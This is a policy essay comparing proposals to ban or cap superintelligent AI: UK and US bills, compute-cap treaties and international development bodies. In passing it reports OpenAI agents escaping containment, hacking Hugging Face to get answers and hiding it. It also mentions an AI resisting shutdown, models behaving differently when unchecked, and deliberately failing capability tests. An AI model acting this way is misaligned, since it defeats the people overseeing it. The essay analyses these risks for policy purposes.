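Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). ControlAI had drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and its page *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

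The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 bills that day. The Commons takes such bills in order and normally stops in mid-afternoon, so it was very unlikely to reach the twelfth. The schedule records no result, and the next available UK Parliament list for one of these Fridays, 4 December, does not include the bill. Its prospects were poor from the start. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, and the government had already declined to support this one.

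In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, three weeks after announcing it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide this. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

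The two measures differ a good deal. The table below compares ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, with Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September.

| | UK: ControlAI's draft | US: Sanders and Casar's summary |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or sideline the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that equals or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; also any AI able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment |
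| Less advanced AI | Bans automated AI research and requires precautions against progress in four dangerous skills | Pauses advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process |
| Maximum penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Penalty for a company | A fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the destruction of its models and equipment | The "corporate death penalty" |
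| International clause | The home secretary must seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting at least every half-year | US policy must be to pursue agreements, work with allies and use tools such as export controls |

Both bills would ban superintelligence permanently, without the conditions for lifting the ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. A person could therefore sign the statement in good faith and oppose both bills.

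The British fines would not frighten a company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions. For an offence that continues, a court could add a daily fine of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. If the court treated a full year of defiance as one continuing offence, the company would pay at most 15 percent of a year's turnover:

10% + (365 × 5% ÷ 365) = 15%

For a laboratory with billions from investors but no sales, the fine for the offence itself could not exceed £18 million. The other penalties would matter more. Executives could face life in prison, and the court would have to confiscate the models, code and chips and order their destruction, except for any it needed as evidence. The American phrase "corporate death penalty" usually means that the state dissolves a company, and no amount of funding would protect a company from that. Sanders and Casar compare the prison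 terms they propose to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Neither country would wait for others before banning superintelligence at home. The usual objection is that a rival would carry on and, if Scher and colleagues are right, soon catch up. The British draft also covers only projects with a substantial part of their work in the United Kingdom, so a developer could escape it by moving the whole project elsewhere. Supporters can answer that showing a suspicious rival an existing ban on domestic companies is better than promising that one might come later. The United States could bring far more leverage to its diplomacy than Britain, because its export controls on chips already influence what other countries can build. The home secretary could satisfy much of the British duty by holding two meetings a year and reporting that the talks had failed.

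### Defining what nobody has built

Legislators have banned things before anyone made them. Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, when nobody had cloned a person. But Parliament could define the offence precisely, as placing in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation, so a doctor would know whether he or she was committing it. An engineer starting a training run would find it harder to know whether it would break a ban on superintelligence, because engineers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until it is trained.

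One way to define superintelligence is to compare it with people, as the American bill does, but this leaves open which people. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a lawyer could argue that leading models already match an ordinary adult on such a range. If that argument succeeded, the ban would apply to products already on sale, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. Cappelletti's report on the bill describes the test as whether a system "exceeds human cognitive ability". That is a higher bar, but a developer still wouldn't know whether to compare the model with an average person or with the best mathematician alive.

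Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the House of Lords, has suggested a more graded scale. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), he recommended a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI into five levels of ability, from that of an unskilled person to superhuman. With levels like these, a court would at least know which humans to compare an AI with. Someone would still have to choose the tasks and write the tests, and a developer could stay within the law by making sure its model failed a few of the tests.

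The British draft avoids comparisons and defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state, without mentioning intelligence. This expresses what legislators fear more clearly than a definition based on cognitive tasks would, but it is hard to test, because letting an AI try to defeat the army would be unsafe. Sobel's earlier proposal for emergency powers to shut down data centres had the same difficulty. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that the proposal defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". A court might not have good evidence of the last of these until it was too late to act on it.

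A definition based on effects can also cover too much. Miotti writes that the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. If the model could do the same in Britain, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that it was able to circumvent the intelligence services and was therefore legally a superintelligence, even though most people would call it only an extremely good hacker.

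ControlAI's draft deals with the difficulty of testing by regulating what it calls precursors, the things a developer would need or would produce on the way to superintelligence. Ministers would have to monitor computing power, though the draft sets no ceiling on it. They would also have to restrict progress in four skills, when an AI can use them without meaningful human direction:

- breaking into computer systems
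- manipulating people into causing serious harm
- acquiring money or other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as weapons

Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding a model for improving these capabilities. Automating AI research would be a crime in itself, with the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence.

This makes the law much easier to enforce, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that a half-trained model would become superintelligent. If a developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills, the court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence and then ask whether the developer had taken that risk seriously enough. A minister could also order a company to stop for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no rule.

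The drawback is that the law would reach well beyond superintelligence. Under the draft, work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. Read literally, that could include training an AI agent to run an online shop more profitably, because the agent would get better at acquiring money on its own. Prosecutors would probably not bring such a case, but the maximum sentence for this offence is life imprisonment, and a cautious company might not want to rely on their discretion.

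The rule on automated research may have the opposite fault. It applies only if no human has specified or approved the AI's aims, designs or methods before each important stage. A researcher who approved forty proposals a day without reading them might keep the company within the law. The draft says that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count for the four skills, but it doesn't repeat this for automated research.

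Better drafting could fix some of these faults. Others come from using criminal law at all, because people need fair warning of what could send them to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that courts can apply words like "reasonable", but judges have centuries of cases about drivers and employers to draw on and none about superintelligence researchers, whose first mistake might be irreversible.

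### Is it too early?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that it is far too early to worry about controlling superhuman AI. In 2024 he compared it to someone in 1925 demanding to know how to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean at near the speed of sound. Nobody could have answered, because nobody had invented the jet engine. Engineers later made jets safe by working on actual jets. On this view, a law written now would regulate a machine whose design nobody knows.

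The comparison is a good argument against writing detailed safety standards for superintelligence. It is a weaker argument against a prohibition, which does not require anyone to know how to make superintelligence safe. It also depends on engineers getting a chance to learn from their mistakes. When two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke apart in flight in 1954, investigators recovered wreckage, traced the failure to metal fatigue and helped designers avoid it. If an AI could resist being shut down and take control of critical infrastructure, as Sobel warned the Commons it might, there might be nobody able to investigate.

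METR's findings about the speed-up at Anthropic also make the timing look different from how it did in 2024. LeCun could still be right that something essential is missing. But if superintelligence is decades away, a ban on superintelligence alone would do little harm in the meantime, because nobody could build it.

That reply doesn't work for precursors. Restrictions on automated research and computer hacking would immediately affect companies, including those that use AI to find and fix security flaws. If LeCun is right, a country would give up useful technology for years to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. Campaigners have to defend that sacrifice, because restricting the precursors makes the ban enforceable.

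British ministers have been more cautious. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but said that the government must take its possible development seriously. An answer in the Lords, in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), similarly described both its definition and its feasibility as matters of debate. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible is a reason to draft a prohibition carefully, but a weak reason to wait unless a government expects to have time to act once the uncertainty is resolved.

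### Can anyone prove it safe without building it?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a more detailed criticism when the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared. He thought the statement was too vague to turn into policy, and he doubted that anyone could show superintelligence to be safe without building it. If so, someone would have to do the forbidden research before the ban could end. Ball expected governments to do it through an officially approved project, which would concentrate a dangerous amount of power in their hands.

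Russell's reading of the statement offers a partial reply. Regulators often require developers to prove that a product is safe before selling it, and they don't usually waive that requirement because it is hard to meet. Bengio hopes that scientists can work out how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people. They could study weaker systems, or prove properties of a design before anyone runs it at full scale. But a drug company can start by giving a small dose to a few volunteers, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for superintelligence. An AI that behaves well when people can still check its work may behave differently when they can't. Scientists might therefore never reach the consensus that the statement requires, and a ban that its supporters called temporary would then become permanent.

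Ball fears that a ban would lead to a monopoly on developing superintelligence. That is no objection for campaigners who never want superintelligence, but it is a serious one for those, like Bengio, who want to reach it safely. They need to say who may do the research and under what supervision. Hausenloy and colleagues accept a monopoly and would give it to one international body, because they think many competing projects would be worse.

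The British draft does more than the American summary to rule out a secret government project. It explicitly binds the Crown, so ministries and the armed forces would have to obey the same prohibition as companies. Sanders and Casar say that no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but they don't specify whether this includes the Pentagon. If the ban left the armed forces free to continue, Chinese officials might suspect that Washington had closed the private projects in order to run its own.

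## The case for a treaty that caps computing power

Under a treaty that caps training compute, inspectors can check a number instead of deciding what counts as superintelligence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would rarely need that definition. This is because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and a company could not defend itself by saying that it intended its model only for another use, such as writing advertisements.

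MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Training compute is easier to regulate because a developer can estimate it before starting, and an outsider with access to the chips can check it. It is also a reasonably good proxy for ability, since more compute generally produces a more capable model.

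Arms control has used numerical limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, which left less to argue about than a ban on "excessively powerful" tests would have.

However, FLOPs measure a model's capability less well than kilotons measure a bomb's explosive power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. Better data, better training methods and letting a finished model work longer on each question can all produce such gains.

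### What the draft would forbid

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 countries that decided most questions by majority vote. The newer arrangement should appeal more to the United States and China because other countries could not outvote them, but it would also let either one block a tighter limit.

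The draft sorts training runs by size. The table's last column uses the drafters' own assumptions about how fast 16 H100 chips could do the training.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
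| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

For a run in the middle tier, a developer would have to show officials its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The Technical Body could pause the run if the model developed worrying abilities. The body could also grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

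People could keep using existing models, however much compute had gone into them. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download, so no treaty could recall them. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving one of them.

The cap is far below the amount of compute that leading developers already use. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the cap allows, and training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 had exceeded ten times the cap. A training run at the cap would cost about a million dollars, so the ban would affect many organisations besides the richest companies.

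The cap is this low because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, when it is sensible to brake hard. This uncertainty is a good reason for a low cap, but it doesn't show that 10²⁴ is the right one. MIRI admits that governments adopting this cap would be gambling that nobody could build superintelligence under it with the methods available when the treaty began.

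### Sixteen chips

A cap on training would achieve little if a company could ignore it in an unregistered warehouse. The draft therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 40 percent of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a single H100 would need 79 years to reach the cap:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 79 years

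Sixteen chips would need about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and run at half their peak speed. Their figure is better for planning, since a cheat would use the fastest method available. Two years would still be longer than any previous training run, and someone might notice it.

The treaty needs both limits. A company could break the training cap in secret if there were no chip limit. With only the chip limit, it could train whatever it liked in a registered data centre, where 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Smaller runs are harder to prevent. A group with 16 unregistered chips could pass the monitoring threshold in a week and reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days without inspectors knowing. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think a model trained with that much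 computation would pose little danger with current methods.

The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rule by accident. A lower limit would leave cheats with less computing power, but governments would struggle to enforce it, because fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, even though 100,000 in one place are easy to find.

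A cheat could also spread a training run across many small clusters and connect them over the internet. The original draft prohibited this but left it feasible. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per unregistered cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. By its estimate, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model this way and require five times as many sites.

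Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips. They would then update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it was, while a university with 24 chips might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

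The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. An appendix to the same draft allows two years to find all clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a small number of large facilities, so governments could register the bulk of it within days. But the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, even if they are a tiny share of the total. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Someone who gathered even 100,000 of them in one secret facility could break the cap in an afternoon.

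### How a fixed cap erodes

Even if everyone obeyed the cap, models trained within it would keep improving as researchers found better methods and data. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same amount of computing power to train, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs once methods had become a hundred times more efficient:

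log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Newer estimates tend to be higher, though they are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, gives its author's best guess as tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, the cap would lose its hundredfold margin in two years. Across the 80 percent range, losing that margin would take between 14 months and six and a half years.

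MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. It found that the compute needed for a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a factor of only about three, but it studied the price of running models rather than the compute used to train them.

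Better training methods weaken the chip limit in the same way. Repeating the Grok 4 training run on 16 H100s would take about a thousand years. If methods improve tenfold each year, training an equally capable model on those chips would take a hundred years if someone started one year from now, ten years if they started in two years, and one year if they started in three. To keep its original protection, the treaty would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to 1.6 after one year and 0.16 after two, which is about the power of an ordinary home computer.

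A reader of MIRI's explanation thought that 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 27 hours, might be enough for superintelligence. If so, governments would need another plan, because they could not inspect every machine that powerful.

However, a cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 came from adopting the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and then finding a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise reports that researchers needed a lot of compute to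 develop and test the most important advances. Researchers limited to small runs might therefore struggle to discover a similarly important advance, or to recognise its value if they did.

This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but they shouldn't rely on it. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the cap would allow runs a million times larger. The Epoch AI essay also attributes much of the recent progress to better data. Strong models can write such data, and the treaty would leave plenty of them in use.

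### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues conclude that the cap would fail unless governments also restricted research. Their draft treaty covers research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which of it to ban and which to allow under supervision. Scientists could still develop AI for a particular use, such as diagnosing disease, if the work did not advance AI's general abilities.

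The drafters argue that governments could enforce this because so few people do the research. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The list of approved techniques would also help, because a developer that wanted to use an illegal discovery in a supervised training run would have to show it to the inspectors. Restricting knowledge also has some precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person works for a private company.

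The ban on research would be much harder to enforce than the ban on large training runs. An AI researcher with a better algorithm may need only the chips that the treaty lets anyone keep, whereas a nuclear physicist with a better bomb design still needs plutonium. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, especially if they worked on a completely different approach to AI.

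The drafters expect some progress to continue anyway, so they would let officials adjust the limits. The Technical Body would test how capable models trained under the cap had become. In an emergency, its director could lower the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. This process is fast for a treaty, but if the research ban failed and methods kept improving tenfold each year, the cap would have to fall by about 17 percent every month, and the two rival governments would have to keep agreeing to ban training runs they had allowed a few weeks earlier.

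AI that can do research would be an even bigger problem for the treaty, because a capable model running on an unregistered computer could carry on the research that the treaty had forbidden the computer's owner to do. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute substantially to building superintelligence, so letting people keep using them seemed safe. METR's findings at Anthropic make that much harder to assume.

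Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, warns in *The Closing Window* that governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which is much harder than controlling the training of new ones. A developer may need 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. Barnett puts the best downloadable models at about one terabyte. A model that size would just fit into the memory of 16 H100s, so a cluster small enough to avoid registration could run it. Deleting a dangerous model would not reassure a rival either, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain.

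Under the treaty, everyone could keep the AI they already have, which is probably its most attractive feature. But if the treaty is delayed until models can do AI research by themselves, governments may have to take those models away from people or monitor how people use them.

### Other ways to set a limit

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP two years before the MIRI draft. Developers would have to follow safety regulations above a lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. The treaty is stricter than the MIRI draft about existing models because it also bans possessing or using a system above the ceiling, so companies would have to switch off their leading chatbots if it took effect now.

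Miotti's treaty also has gaps that the MIRI draft closes. It requires states to report "large concentrations" of hardware but does not say how many chips count as one. It defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, so the treaty, read literally, would miss most of the work in a modern training run. Scher and colleagues count operations in whatever format the developer uses, and convert them to a 16-bit standard if that gives a higher total. Miotti expected the ceiling to need lowering and would have states review it at least once a year, but by the newer estimates it could become nine-tenths less effective between reviews.

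*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti's organisation ControlAI published in 2024, relies more on national regulators, who would license developers, shut down dangerous training runs and limit AI's ability to improve itself. The regulators would be independent of politicians, which might stop a government from going easy on its own companies, but the Chinese Communist Party seems unlikely to create a regulator that it cannot overrule.

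In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a hard cap on the computing power used to train an AI system and a ceiling on how fast a finished system may compute. The ceiling would address a weakness in the MIRI draft, which allows the owner of an existing model to get more out of it by giving it more computing power.

Aguirre would also count training compute more strictly. If a developer used a large model to write a small model's training data, the compute that went into the large model would count towards the small model's total. Otherwise developers could pass on much of a large model's ability with little compute. The Epoch AI essay describes an early case in which DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with only 3 percent of its training compute. To enforce Aguirre's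 rule, inspectors would need to know where the training data came from, which would be very hard for text from the internet, where human and AI writing are mixed together.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a threshold above which models would be audited instead of banned, however large they were. Auditors would examine each model, along with the developer's security and management, and an international network of government safety institutes could halt the work if they found the risk unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit whose staff co-wrote the paper, calls this proposal a Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

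Governments would find this much easier to accept, because AI companies could continue until someone found a problem. But the safety institutes would have to recognise a dangerous model in time, and MIRI wants to avoid relying on that judgement. They would also have to stop a company with billions of dollars at stake, based on a test that the company would probably dispute. Under a fixed cap, the dispute would be about how many operations the company had performed.

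### What compliance would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their treaty. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the industry and its investors would lose money.

Companies could still earn money from their existing models, so their chips would not become worthless. But they are paying for far more computing power than the treaty would let them use for training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run at the cap would cost about as much as Anthropic now spends in 15 minutes. Investors who had bought shares because they expected much better models would probably sell.

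The treaty could disrupt people's lives more if verification worked badly. Under the draft, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. People would then lose some of the AI services they already had, and a treaty that voters had barely noticed might become very unpopular.

Restrictions on chip research could affect products that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring AI chip factories would not disrupt other products much, because inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip. But their draft also restricts advances in manufacturing, and factories use some of the same processes for both kinds of chip. Holding back AI chip manufacturing for 20 years would be difficult without also slowing improvements in phones and laptops.

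The treaty would also reduce freedom, because governments would track where AI researchers worked and interview them about their work. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

Whether the treaty is worth the sacrifices depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. At those odds, avoiding catastrophe is well worth giving up some economic growth and better chatbots. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would see the treaty as an enormous sacrifice for very little.

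### A treaty in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the whole draft at once, so they sketch a series of steps toward it. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Each would also begin to track its own chips. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate the caps, test ways of verifying them, and bring in other countries.

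Barnett recommends measures that governments could take now without committing to a halt. They could require new AI chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. They could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that seem unlikely to cooperate with inspectors later. These steps would cost little compared with a halt, and would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI development or make it more cautious.

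A compute cap gets weaker as AI methods improve, which leaves less time to build trust step by step, as arms control has often done. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. If AI methods improved only threefold a year for nine years, they would become nearly 20,000 times more efficient. A developer could then train a model as capable as Grok 4 with about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could perform in less than three weeks.

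## The case for a single international development body

A compute cap would stop people from building superintelligence, but it would not help anyone find out whether they could build it safely. People who hope superintelligence will cure diseases would want somebody to keep working on it, and a government that expected the ban to collapse would have a reason to do so in secret. Hausenloy and colleagues would let the work continue at a single body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), and ban it everywhere else.

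### One laboratory

The ban would rely at first on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. In 2023 almost all AI developers used these providers, which already tracked the size of the training runs they hosted, so governments could order them to refuse large ones. This would be harder now, because a developer that owns its data centres, as the maker of Grok does, doesn't need a provider's permission. In the longer term, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

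Inside MAGIC, researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. They would look for equally capable designs that people could understand and prove safe. Only after finding them would researchers slowly move on to more capable models, and they would stop whenever they could not prove the next one safe. Safer designs are likely to be less capable and less profitable than dangerous ones, a disadvantage that researchers call the safety tax. A monopoly can accept this disadvantage more easily than a company with competitors can.

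This partly answers Dean Ball's worry that nobody could end a ban without doing the forbidden research. Miotti's treaty includes a similar exit. An international agency would study how to control powerful AI and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far for safer designs. If the proofs never came, the ban would in effect be permanent, though MAGIC could continue its research.

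The laboratory would be one of the most secure places on Earth. Its most sensitive computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would see only their own part of the work and accept monitoring of their private lives. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and anyone who left could not join similar projects. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

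Any country could join, but most members would enforce the ban and share the results without seeing the research. The first results would probably be scientific, like those from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. These would be easy to share, because giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing. Members would argue more over the profits from an AI that could do most people's jobs, and Hausenloy and colleagues say only that members should divide them fairly. They also don't say how members would vote, so it is unclear who could order the laboratory to build a more capable model, or to stop.

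*Taking control* (2023) describes MAGIC as a way to put dangerous AI under democratic oversight and pairs it with a global compute cap so that the laboratory would not have to race anyone. Many later proposals for a joint project leave out the compute cap.

### CERN, Intelsat and a plan with no joint laboratory

CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries set up in 1954. Its members share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone, but other countries are free to build their own. A "CERN for AI" can therefore mean little more than a large shared budget. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a July 2024 news report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had signalled support for one costing €100 billion. Spending on that scale might help Europe catch up, but it would not make anyone else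 slow down.

*My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a December 2024 blog post by Brundage, describes a more ambitious version in which companies and countries would pool their work in a single civilian project. They would first secure the chips and data centres, because thieves would otherwise take whatever the project invented. They would then agree on a safety plan, and only after that build AI far beyond human ability and distribute it around the world.

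Brundage leaves open how far the project would replace other developers. He hopes it would get so far ahead that a reckless competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety, which would give the project's researchers time to be careful. This could work among member countries, but a country outside the project would see its huge lead as the kind of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage.

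The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a different model, Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 that built and owned a global system of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a better guide than CERN or the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. MacAskill gives a detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), but warns that many of the details are probably wrong.

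His "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and Taiwan would not be a founder, to make the project easier for China to accept. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to compete would get some of the profits and cheap access to the AI. Countries that stayed out without agreeing to this would lose all AI-related trade.

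This project would eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill accepts that it would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks this is worth it for a lead that would let the project stop for a few months at a dangerous moment. The project would also restrict outsiders far less than MAGIC would. Members would need permission only for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit and twice what Grok 4 took. This plan would do little for a government that wants nobody to build superintelligence soon.

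*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, does not include a joint laboratory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that American and Chinese companies would keep training their own models, in data centres that both governments could audit. The two governments would set a limit on the models' capabilities and raise it together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when the models were about as capable as the most brilliant people, and spend around ten years using them to work out how to control anything smarter.

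If the audits worked, Plan A would offer much of the reassurance of a joint laboratory without requiring rivals to work for the same organisation. It would also leave more than one organisation in charge of powerful AI. The drawback is that each company would have to keep its models secure and under control, whereas MAGIC would have only one laboratory to guard.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. A group led by David Lilienthal had set out the idea that March in a report for Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape the report. The financier Bernard Baruch revised and presented the plan, and it became known as the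 Baruch Plan.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons* quotes its conclusion that there was "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" if a ban relied only on inspection and similar policing. Much of the machinery for making nuclear fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the report proposed making an international authority the sole owner of the technology.

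In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch explained how a single international authority would make inspection easier. The authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license the harmless ones. Seeing anyone else run a dangerous plant would then be an "unambiguous danger signal". MAGIC would give inspectors the same advantage, as would a compute cap.

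Baruch also wanted his authority to lead the world in nuclear research, so that it would understand what a cheat might be doing. For AI, leading in research could help with the erosion of the cap. MAGIC's researchers would discover how much could be done with little computing power, and could tell governments how far to lower the cap.

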